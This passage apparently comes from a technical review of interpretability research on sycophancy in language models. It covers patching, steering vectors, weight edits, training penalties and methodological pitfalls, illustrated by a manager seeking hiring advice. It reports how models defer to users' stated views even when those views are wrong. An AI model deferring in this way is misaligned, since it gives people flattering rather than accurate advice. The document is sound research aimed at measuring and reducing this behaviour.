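| Model | User is a beginner | User is an expert | Third person is a beginner | Third person is an expert |
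|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

The first two columns, where users describe themselves, mostly support Wang and colleagues. Only Pythia changed by more than four points, and most models agreed slightly less with experts. In the last two columns, the first four models, which were further trained to follow instructions, all agreed more with a third person who was an expert, by 6 to 11 points. The other three models, which did not have that training, show no consistent pattern. Wang and colleagues' own data therefore give Joswin and colleagues some support.

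Wang and colleagues explain the lack of an effect by arguing that models don't encode the user's expertise. They reduced activations from Llama's last layer to their main directions of variation and found that the three levels of expertise overlapped. This is weak evidence because the last layer mostly contains what the model needs for its next word, and a model could encode expertise in earlier layers, at other positions, or in a direction with too little variation to show up. A probe for expertise at each layer would be a fairer test. The levels also weren't identical in their comparison. Similarity was 0.997 between intermediate and advanced users but 0.903 between beginners and advanced users.

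If models do give beginners and experts equal weight when they state their own views, that counts against the charitable explanation that the model treats the user's opinion as evidence. A model that did so should give the expert's opinion more weight. It might discount users' claims about their expertise, but then it is hard to see why it would rely on their answers. Either way, the manager couldn't assume that the model gave her view weight because she knows about hiring.

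### Pretraining or alignment training

Developers build a language model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and give replies that people rate highly. Gupta and colleagues (July 2026) hold that alignment training creates the mechanism behind sycophancy, whereas *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026) holds that alignment training tunes a mechanism that formed during pretraining.

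Chen and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten strongest answer retrieval heads. The retrieval heads' average effect barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.118. But the average effect of the early heads that were strongest after training rose from 0.051 to 0.116. On this evidence, alignment training more than doubled the influence of early heads that pretraining had already produced.

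It is less clear that those heads did the same job in the pretrained model. That model does not represent a user and an assistant taking turns, so Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with the bare statement "The answer is (B)". The prompt then repeated "The answer is (" for the model to complete. B is a reasonable prediction of how such a text would continue, and predicting it needn't involve deferring to anyone. Pretraining may have produced heads that track an answer stated earlier in the text, and alignment training may have given them more weight when a user is speaking.

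The same interpretation could apply to the three models without instruction training in Wang and colleagues' study. One of them, Falcon 7B, agreed with users the most of all seven models, choosing the wrong answer about 90% of the time when users described their own expertise. These models also agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe", so even that preference doesn't require alignment training. But a model that only continues text could easily treat the "I" who believes the answer is B as the person who goes on to write the answer.

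The two positions may therefore differ less than they seem to. The components seem to come from pretraining, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, but alignment training could still be largely responsible for the model using them to favour a user's view. A better test would give a model the same written dialogue before and after alignment training, with one speaker stating a view and another answering. Attributing the view first to the person asking and then to a bystander would show whether the early heads respond to who holds it, and whether they did so before alignment training.

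## Steering and removing directions linked to agreement

Patching transfers everything that differs between two activations. To make a narrower change, researchers can add a single direction to the activations, which is called steering, or remove it. They then check how the answer changes.

### Adding a direction and projecting one out

A steering vector is usually a difference-of-means direction, such as the one from users who oppose delegation to users who favour it. While the model answers a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector v to the residual stream:

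h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. A positive α moves the activation toward those that occur when the user is in favour, and a negative α moves it the other way.

To remove the direction instead, the researcher rescales v to length 1, which gives u, and subtracts however much of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the direction to remove is u = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·u = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and subtracting the part of h along u gives h′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). The result has no component along u, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. Researchers call this subtraction projecting the direction out.

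Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while projection removes the differences between activations. Suppose h·u is 5 when the manager favours delegation, 3 when she opposes it and 4 when she gives no view, and that each unit adds 1.5 to the logit difference between "delegate" and "keep":

| Intervention | She favours it | She opposes it | Effect of her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
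| Subtract one unit of u | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| Project u out | −5.5 | −5.5 | 0 |
| Set h·u to 4, the no-view value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Steering makes the model recommend delegation less strongly, but the user's view influences the answer as much as before. Projection removes that influence, but it also makes the model recommend firmly against delegation, because it sets the value along the direction to zero, which is further from "favour" than the value for any real user who opposes delegation. Replacing the value with the one from neutral prompts avoids this. Real models are less linear than the example, so steering can also change how much the user's view influences the answer. But a fall in agreement after steering doesn't by itself show that the model has become less deferential.

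### What each intervention can show

If adding the direction makes the model recommend delegation more often, the direction can change the advice, but it may not have influenced the reply the manager received. Steering the model strongly enough toward the word "delegate" would also change the advice, whatever had produced the original reply.

Removing the direction tests whether this recommendation depended on it. If the recommendation changes, it depended on something along that direction. If it doesn't change, the model may still have the same information in other directions or at other token positions.

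Neither intervention shows that the direction represents the manager's view. As with probes, the direction may partly reflect something else that differs between the two groups of prompts, such as their tone or the model's upcoming answer.

Adding and removing the same directions can have very different effects. For *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and had Gemma 2 respond to each as a neutral assistant and as three personas. One persona agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. They found the eight main directions in which each persona's activations differed from the neutral ones. Adding these directions to neutral runs reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for the approval-seeking persona, 86% for the warm one and 40% for the conflict-avoiding one. Removing them from the persona runs changed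 the model's next-word predictions by less than 7%.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model stores the information redundantly. This is plausible, but the 7% is hard to interpret. On their scale, 100% is the change caused by setting a whole layer to zero, which would badly damage almost any output. Even a meaningful change of persona might therefore score only a few percent. They also removed the directions only at the last token, so later attention heads could still copy the information from earlier tokens.

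### Testing whether steering spares correct agreement

A vector that makes a model agree less with users who are wrong might also make it agree less with users who are right. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Matthew Buchan tested this on Llama 3 8B. He wrote two opposed stances on each of 25 topics and ran each of the 50 items 20 times. In each item, the user states one stance, such as "Cats are better than dogs", and asks for a yes or no. He prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation.

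Before steering, the model agreed with both sides on seven topics, mostly matters of taste, with an average agreement rate of 93%. On settled facts, it endorsed the true claims and rejected the false ones. Buchan then subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, and added the resulting direction at layer 8 while the model replied.

| Kind of topic | Example | Change in agreement, by stance |
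|---|---|---|
| Taste | Cats or dogs | −92% and −75% |
| Opinions that training may favour | Remote or office work | −65% and −25% |
| Common misconceptions | How much of the brain people use | −24% and −20% |
| Settled facts | The Earth is flat or round | No change for false claims, −20% for true ones |

On the seven topics where the model had agreed with both sides, steering cut agreement by 89%. On true factual claims with a similar starting rate of agreement (96%), it cut agreement by 14%. The vector therefore reduced sycophantic agreement far more, but it also made the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round. The size of the drop on factual claims is uncertain because the paper gives 14% in this comparison and 20% for settled facts as a group. With random directions, tested on a subset of items, the drops in the two kinds of agreement differed by only 7 points, compared with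 75 for the steering vector.

Steering's harm to factual answers appears only when the user says something true, so a test that measured only agreement with opinions and false claims would have missed it. Llama agreed with false claims such as a flat Earth less than 6% of the time even without steering, so that rate had almost no room to fall. The results would have shown a large drop on opinions and no change on facts, making the intervention look precise.

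The same could happen in the manager's case. A researcher who tested a steered model only on enthusiasts with bad plans would see fewer recommendations to delegate and might call that a success. The test also needs users who favour a good plan and users who rightly oppose a bad one.

Very low agreement isn't independence either. Let a₁ be how often the model agrees with users who favour delegation, and a₂ how often it agrees with users who oppose it. If every reply recommends one course or the other, then:

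total effect of the view = a₁ + a₂ − 1

If the model agrees with users on each side 93% of the time, the effect of the user's view is 86 points. If steering cuts both agreement rates to 9%, the effect is −82 points. The model now usually contradicts the user, so its advice still depends largely on the user's view. Buchan's results don't show this directly, because a model that answers "no" to both cats and dogs may just be declining to choose. But a researcher who steers advice should aim for agreement rates that add up to 100%, where the effect is zero, rather than the lowest possible rates.

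### Why steering affected some agreement more

To find an explanation, Buchan compared the main directions of variation in the activations during sycophantic agreement with those during factual agreement. Their similarity was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical, against 0.32 when he split the same activations at random. The two kinds of agreement therefore occupied distinct subspaces, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. He concluded that a distinction can be readable from the residual stream without being "writable" by adding a vector to it.

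He offers two explanations. A few attention heads may carry the distinction, which is then diluted when the residual stream adds up the heads' outputs. If so, steering those heads should be more selective. Alternatively, the distinction may emerge only as the model writes its reply, in which case steering heads at one layer should fail too. Genadi and colleagues did reduce sycophancy most by steering a few heads, but a larger reduction doesn't show that genuine agreement was spared.

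A simpler possibility is that the model agrees more firmly about facts. With 20 runs per item, a claim the model affirms 98% of the time looks the same as one it affirms 99.99% of the time. But lowering the log odds by 5 would cut the first rate to about 25% and the second only to about 98.5%. So even when the starting rates look similar, steering could push every answer equally toward "no" and mostly overturn the weakly held ones. Buchan acknowledges that his measure of sycophancy, the lower of the two agreement rates on a topic, may partly reflect how weakly the model agrees. The measure predicted the effect of steering well on 12 new topics (r = 0.84).

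The results also depend on the casual prompt, which asked the model to act as a friend. In a neutral version without that instruction, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering, and it fell to 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. A manager's question to a business assistant is probably closer to these two versions. Steering also did more harm in the neutral version, where there was little sycophancy to remove. At a lower strength, it cut agreement with true claims from 100% to 70%, compared with a cut of only 3% in the casual version. These findings come from one model, and the same method hardly worked on Mistral 7B, where sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%.

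Other steering vectors may reduce accuracy less. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested persona directions on a Qwen model, using eight true and eight false claims. With the skeptic and judge directions, the model gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering and with a conventional vector against sycophancy. However, only the eight true claims can reveal excessive disagreement. Zero errors in eight trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31%, so the result doesn't rule out a loss as large as the one Buchan found.

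Besides preserving correct agreement, a good adviser needs to respond to real evidence and resist unsupported doubt. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* counts a steering setting as selective if it improves both of the model's scores for responding to real evidence without making the model yield more to unsupported doubt. Only 5 of 36 settings passed. Orthogonalizing the directions, which means subtracting the part that one shares with another, raised this to 10. Steering attention heads in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 produced the clearest gains, which fits the idea that heads allow more selective steering.

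For questions with fixed options, the researcher must also check that the vector isn't just making the word "Agree" more likely. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reverses the order of the options, steers only the prompt or only the answer, and substitutes random directions of the same size. Steering only the prompt is probably the most useful of these checks for the manager, because a vector that works only when added to the answer may be changing which word the model picks without changing how it uses her view.

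### Separating sycophancy from genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose directions for agreeing with true and false claims diverged in the middle layers of Qwen3 30B, also tested whether they could steer these behaviours separately. They added a third behaviour, exaggerated praise of the user. They measured selectivity as the change in the target behaviour divided by the largest change in either of the others:

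selectivity = |change in target| / |largest change in another behaviour|

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

These ratios seem to contradict Buchan, but much of the selectivity for agreement could come from the design. The models could already answer the questions, so before steering they accepted nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction for agreement in general would have produced the same pattern. Pushing it up would mainly increase acceptance of false claims, because the models already accepted nearly all the true ones, and pushing it down would mainly reduce acceptance of true claims, because they already rejected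 nearly all the false ones.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence for separate directions. Before steering one behaviour, they projected the directions for the other two out of its vector, and what remained still changed the target behaviour. If the vector for sycophantic agreement had represented only a general tendency to agree, the projection should have left little that could change the behaviour. The evidence that praise is separate is also stronger, because steering sycophantic agreement up could have increased praise but barely did.

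They also projected each behaviour's directions out of the activations. A detector for that behaviour then fell to about chance, while detectors for the others still worked in the later layers. This shows that the model encodes the behaviours separately, but it doesn't test whether the model relies on these directions when it answers, because they measured the detector's score and not the model's answer.

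Sycophancy had more room to fall in a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Before steering, Qwen3 30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of replies and with true claims in only 5.8%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 percentage points and agreement with true claims by 0.2. Combined with a test in the opposite direction, these results give a selectivity of 25.7. Relative to their starting rates, however, sycophantic agreement fell by 9% and genuine agreement by about 3%, a ratio of less than 3. More than 90% of the sycophantic agreement remained. Most of it apparently didn't depend on this direction at this layer, or the steering was too weak to show that it did.

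The most useful result for the manager is probably that praise is separate from agreement. An assistant steered to stop calling her plan brilliant could still recommend it because she likes it.

### A single weight matrix

Researchers can also change a direction in the model's weights, which affects every prompt without any intervention while the model runs. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, traces sycophancy in ten of eleven open models to one matrix in one feed-forward layer. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple terms:

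W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the incoming vector lies along a direction b, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and writes it along another direction a. When Noël weakened the strongest part of the matrix, the sycophancy rate fell by 31 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. Amplifying the same part raised the rate by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs.

The best evidence for the theory is that it also predicted a failure. Before any test of behaviour, Noël expected from the weights alone that the method would not work on Mistral 7B, where no single layer stands out, and it didn't. Noël's companion abstract, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, adds that strong compression can damage other abilities, although a suitable amount made Gemma 4 E2B both less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

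These results show that the strength of the matrix affects how often the model sides with the user. They don't establish causal mediation, although Noël considers them proof of it. Mediation also requires that the user's view changes what passes through the matrix, and that this change alters the answer. Weakening a general tendency to choose the option a prompt mentions would lower the same forced-choice rate. The matrix could count as a locus of deference only if the edited models passed Buchan's test by continuing to agree with users who are right.

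The claim is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that removing certain attention heads restored many correct answers. The heads would carry the user's opinion to the position where the model answers, and a feed-forward matrix could then strengthen the opinion's influence.

### Directions for approval-seeking

An informal experiment on Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, published as a forum post without peer review, tested the idea that sycophantic models have something like a drive to please and that steering against it would help. It derived directions from short stories about different emotions, then combined the directions for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing into a "compliance" direction. Adding this direction raised the rate of sycophantic replies from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and from about 17% to 62% in Gemma.

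Positive emotion, rather than the approval-seeking suggested by the evidence above, seems to explain why the compliance direction increased sycophancy. The compliance direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma with a direction for positive emotion, represented by happy, loving and proud. It no longer increased sycophancy once positive emotion was projected out of it, whereas the positive emotion direction still did after compliance was projected out.

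The post interprets this as a reversal, with pure compliance reducing sycophancy. In Qwen, however, the rate fell only from about 20% to 18%, which may be a difference of two replies across the 100 test prompts. The safer conclusion is that the direction increased sycophancy through the part it shared with positive emotion, and that the label "approval-seeking" was misleading.

The test prompts, which included bad business ideas, all contained a claim or plan that deserved criticism, so the experiment can't show whether the directions also affect agreement with good ideas. A single language model judged the replies. The directions were derived from stories and may partly reflect how such stories are written. The post also acknowledges that ordinary sycophantic replies may not involve these directions at all.

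### Measuring reliance with a gradient

Running a separate intervention for every direction and every reply is slow. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, work at the interpretability company Goodfire and use a quicker measure of how much an output relies on a concept:

reliance = (∇s(h)·u) × (h·u)

Here s(h) is the output, such as the logit difference between "delegate" and "keep", as a function of the activation h. The gradient ∇s(h) lists how fast s changes as each number in h increases. The first factor therefore measures how sensitive the output is to movement along the concept direction u, and the second measures how far this activation lies along u.

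Take the activation from before, with h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), and two models that differ only in how later layers use it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Position along u, h·u | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Gradient | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Gradient along u | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 |
| Reliance | 2.6 | 0 |

If u is the direction for the manager's view, both models encode her view equally strongly, but only model A relies on it. When the output s is a linear function of the activation, reliance equals the drop in s when the researcher projects u out of the activation. In model A, s drops by 2.6, from 3.5 to 0.9, while in model B it stays at 1.8.

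The measure can fail when the output is not linear. Suppose s equals h·u up to a maximum of 1, and h·u is 2.6. A small change along u doesn't affect s, so the gradient and the reliance are both 0, even though projecting u out lowers s from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, another measure that Fel and colleagues consider, fixes this by averaging the gradient as h·u goes from 0 to 2.6. The average is 1/2.6, and multiplying it by 2.6 gives 1, which matches the drop in s.

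### Training a model to rely less on agreement

The gradient-based measure is cheap enough to use during training. Fel and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = task loss + λ × average of reliance²

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first test used images of birds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could succeed by using the background. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 52% with ordinary training and between 93% and 98% with various reliance penalties.

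In a version of the experiment with most of the model frozen, penalizing a difference-of-means direction gave about 90% accuracy on the hardest group, compared with about 80% for a logistic probe's direction. The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one along which the model's activations change when the concept changes.

They then applied the penalty to sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. Its developers had trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, which made it much more sycophantic. Yet a language model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples, and more often in the rejected replies. A likely explanation is that most of the preferred replies came from a large model that is far more sycophantic than the small model that wrote the rejected ones. Training on the differences between their replies could pass on the tendency even though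 few of the replies look sycophantic.

Fel and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction from the model before preference training, then penalized reliance on it during that training. The output s was the model's preference for one reply over the other. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer an exam question, objected with a message such as "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake", and counted how often the model changed its answer. With the penalty, this rate stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept nearly all the gains on six general benchmarks. Removing 30,000 suspicious training pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. After training with the penalty, a new probe could still detect sycophancy in the 7B model's activations.

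This is strong evidence that the direction matters for how the model acquires the behaviour, since the training data were the same with and without the penalty. It is weaker evidence that reduced reliance explains the improvement. Other measures of reliance, such as replacing the activation's position along u with that of another example, worked on the bird images but not here. Fel and colleagues suspect that the successful penalty works by greatly changing the direction of the training updates.

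The test also counts every changed answer as sycophantic, so a model can score well by being stubborn, and general benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem. The user in the test objects without naming another answer, and in Llama 3.1 8B that kind of doubt acted through largely different attention heads from a stated opinion. A model trained this way might keep its advice when the manager objects but still be swayed by the view she stated at the start.

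## How internal attributions go wrong

Some errors come from the design of a single study. A probe can learn confounded labels, Buchan's steering vector weakened true agreement along with the sycophantic kind, and the last-layer patch in Wang and colleagues probably carried over a finished answer. Other errors come from the methods themselves and can mislead even a researcher whose prompts and labels are sound. Some make a model seem to rely on the user's view when it doesn't, and others hide actual reliance.

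### Directions that create the effect they seem to find

Researchers sometimes patch one direction instead of a whole activation. They leave the rest of the activation alone and copy only its position along a direction u of length 1:

h patched = h + (h source·u − h·u)u

Suppose the activation at one layer has two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 when the manager favours delegation and −1 when she opposes it, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 in both cases, although increasing it by 1 would add 2 to the logit difference between "delegate" and "keep". Her view can't influence the recommendation through this layer, because a has no effect and b is the same whichever view she holds.

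Now the researcher patches along the diagonal, u = (0.71, 0.71). The "favour" activation (1, 0) lies at 0.71 along u, and the "oppose" activation (−1, 0) lies at −0.71. Multiplying the difference, 1.41, by u gives (1, 1), and adding this to the "oppose" activation gives (0, 1). The patch has set b to 1, so the model leans toward delegation.

| What the researcher copies into the "oppose" run | Patched activation | Change in logit difference |
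|---|---|---|
| a alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| b alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Position along (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | +2 |
| Position along (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) | −2 |

A researcher who tried only the diagonal would conclude that this layer carries the user's view to the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, the diagonal combines a disconnected direction, a, with a dormant one, b. The risk is greatest when researchers train the direction to change the output, because training rewards such combinations. Disconnected directions are also plentiful. A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers internally but outputs only 768, so it ignores at least three-quarters of the independent directions.

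Makelov and colleagues found an example in that model, using the sentences in which John gives something to Mary. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer so that patching it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas copying the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%, making the model slightly more confident in the right name. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the patch's effect fell to 13.5%. The effect of a direction they trained in the residual stream fell much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%, and copying the whole activation there also had a large effect (123.6%).

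Removing the ignored part works as a check in the two-number example. Without a, the diagonal becomes b, and patching b changes nothing. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the check also rejects sound directions. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third hidden number carries the input, so copying it from a run where x is 5 into a run where x is 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the ignored part of this direction before patching, they get an output of only 1.8.

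That figure depends on the length of the vector used for patching. The formula requires a length of 1, but removing the ignored part leaves a vector less than half as long, and Wu and colleagues patch with that shortened vector. With the length restored, the output is 5 again and the sound direction passes, but so does the illusory direction in the same network. Both pass because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden numbers, and removing the ignored part turns both candidates into that direction. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a direction is sound.

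Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because the patch shows something real about how the network can respond. That is fair, but the manager needs to know what influenced her recommendation in an ordinary run. In the two-number example, her view had no influence through that layer, regardless of how the layer responds to a patch.

A simpler check, which needs no training, is to compare the direction's effect with that of the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the table, for example, the effects of +2 and −2 add up to 0. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest would push the answer the other way.

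Copying activations along a single direction can overstate a layer's effect even where the layer does carry the user's view. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, the user's view changes it by (1, 0), and later layers respond to a + b. Copying the whole activation then has an effect of 1, which is the layer's real contribution. Copying only the position along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) has an effect of about 1.21, because this also moves b, which the user's view leaves unchanged.

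The excess can be large. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction at the last state before the output to flip the verdict on a movie review. Its effect was 2.0 to 4.8 times the total effect of changing the review itself. The training had rewarded making the new answer ever more likely. They report that when they instead trained directions to match the total effect, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

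Their comparison can show that an effect is inflated, but it can't identify which direction encodes the view. In the last example, the direction that her view changes, (1, 0), and the direction that the later layers respond to, (1, 1), both have an effect of exactly 1. Researchers who patch whole heads, as Chen and colleagues did to find their opinion heads, avoid this problem because they don't train a direction.

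### Components that make up for a removed one

Ablation has the opposite bias. If later components make up for what the researcher removed, the answer hardly changes, and the removed component seems unimportant. A researcher might remove the attention heads that carry information about the manager's view, see that the model still recommends delegation, and wrongly conclude that the recommendation was based on the merits of delegating.

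*The Hydra Effect* (2023) described how another layer can compensate when researchers remove an attention layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect compensation across model sizes and families. That study replaced each attention head's output with that head's output on other text, so using replacements other than zeros does not prevent compensation.

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are largely responsible for copying Mary's name into the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Judged by that change alone, the three heads appear to account for about a tenth of the model's preference for the right name. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

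To find such backups, Gong and colleagues removed each of the other heads in turn and measured how much the output changed, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads already removed. Removing a backup matters little in the first case and much more in the second. Ranking heads by this increase separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model is damaged.

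The method is less precise than a reader might infer from 0.941. Only 8 of the 141 candidate heads are backups, and the average precision, which is higher when real backups rank near the top, was 0.557. A researcher would still have to test the top candidates. Gong and colleagues did this by removing the main heads and holding their selected heads at their original outputs, which sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. The researcher also has to know which main heads to remove first, and nobody has yet established which those are when a model gives advice.

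What a small drop means depends on how the compensation works. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference for "delegate", but removing it lowers the difference by only 1. There are two possible explanations:

- **A backup that switches on.** Another component did nothing while the head was working and adds 2 once it is gone. The original recommendation relied on the head for all 3, and ablation understates this.
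- **A counterweight that was always there.** Another component was subtracting 2 in response to the head. Removing the head removes this opposition too, and the head's net effect really was 1.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components act as counterweights rather than as backups that switch on. They had four models judge whether statements were true, found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and set those neurons to several values between their normal level and their level on the opposite statement. The later components' responses mostly changed linearly, whereas a backup should do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the response at intermediate settings with a median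 error of 9% of its range.

Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's name-copying heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights. This is evidence against describing those heads as dormant backups. However, the line holds only between the values a neuron takes on the two matched statements, and setting a component to zero often puts it well outside that range. The other experiments cover one task with a one-word answer and components whose outputs relate to words such as "true" and "false". Both counterweights and dormant backups may exist.

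Compensation can also have several sources within one model, so a search for backup heads alone would miss part of it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of compensation. A broad response from other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51 logits of this. The rest came from heads that normally suppress the model's leading answer and from the final rescaling of the activations.

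### Activations the model would never produce

An intervention can put the model in a state that no prompt would cause, and the model's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. The diagonal patch did this, because neither version of the manager's prompt produces (0, 1). Steering too hard can also do this, and so can setting a component to zero when its output is never near zero.

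Causal interventions can misrepresent a component's role when they produce unusual activations. An unusual activation may exaggerate the role by triggering a response that ordinary prompts never trigger, or hide it by disrupting the later layers that would have used the component's information. It does no harm if it is unusual only in ways that no later layer uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods often produce unnatural activations, and it distinguishes harmless cases from pernicious ones.

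One check is to measure how far the patched activation is from normal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score replies during training, records the average and spread of each component's activations on ordinary inputs. It then calculates the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly how many standard deviations it lies from the average after accounting for correlations between its values. If b normally averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05, a patch that sets it to 1 is about 20 standard deviations out, which any sensible threshold would flag.

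The library's default threshold of 2 can be too low for activations with many dimensions. If an activation consists of n independent, normally distributed numbers, its distance from the average is typically about √n. That is 64 for the 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every ordinary activation unless the distance is rescaled. A researcher can instead set the threshold using ordinary activations that were not used to estimate the average and spread, for example at the distance that 99% of them fall within.

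The library treats a flagged activation as harmless if the patch has less than 10% of the original effect, and as pernicious otherwise. This is useful for deciding which results to examine, but a large effect from an unusual activation isn't necessarily spurious. The activation may be unusual because it contains an especially strong version of the manager's view.

The check can also miss unnatural combinations. When a researcher copies a head's output from the "favour" run into the "oppose" run, that output is normal for the head. But it now indicates that the manager is in favour while the rest of the model is processing a prompt that says she is opposed, a combination that may never occur on a real prompt. Checking each component separately can't detect this. Measuring the activations in later layers would help, since a strange combination may push them outside their normal range.

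Researchers can also try to prevent the problem. *Addressing divergent representations* reports that changing how learned interventions are trained can make them work better on unfamiliar inputs. Those tests used synthetic tasks, so it is unclear how much the change would help with stated opinions.

### Rival explanations that pass the same test

Even with natural activations and no compensation, an experiment's results may fit several incompatible explanations. For example, a network could compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could instead check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then output 1 if either check succeeds. Both procedures give the same output for every input, but they use different intermediate steps.

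*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks on functions such as XOR and searched them exhaustively. It found many different parts of a network that each computed XOR perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one part. Large models have far more components to choose from, so this ambiguity is unlikely to be smaller there.

A flexible method makes this worse. To test an explanation, researchers often learn a map that translates between the model's activations and the explanation's variables. They then patch a variable and count how often the output changes as the explanation predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can always make an explanation fit perfectly. It also reports that non-linear maps scored over 80% on models with random weights. Those models had not learned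 anything, so the scores must have come mostly from the maps. This biases the test toward whatever explanation the researcher set out to test.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the proof's conclusion, but it can miss information that a model stores in another form. In experiments with bird images, Fel and colleagues removed the average difference between one layer's activations for land and water backgrounds. A newly trained linear probe could then barely detect the background, with an AUC of 0.59, while a non-linear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, a linear probe could detect it again. A researcher who allowed only linear maps at the earlier layer would have concluded that the background information was gone.

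A better safeguard is to run the same procedure on a model with random weights, much as a control task measures how much a probe can memorise. If the explanation fits that model nearly as well as the trained one, the fit is poor evidence for the explanation. The researcher should also write down a rival explanation and find a prompt for which the two predict different results. For example, an attention head might carry either "she favours delegation" or "such software has worked for her". A prompt from a manager who favours delegation but has never used such software would distinguish the two.

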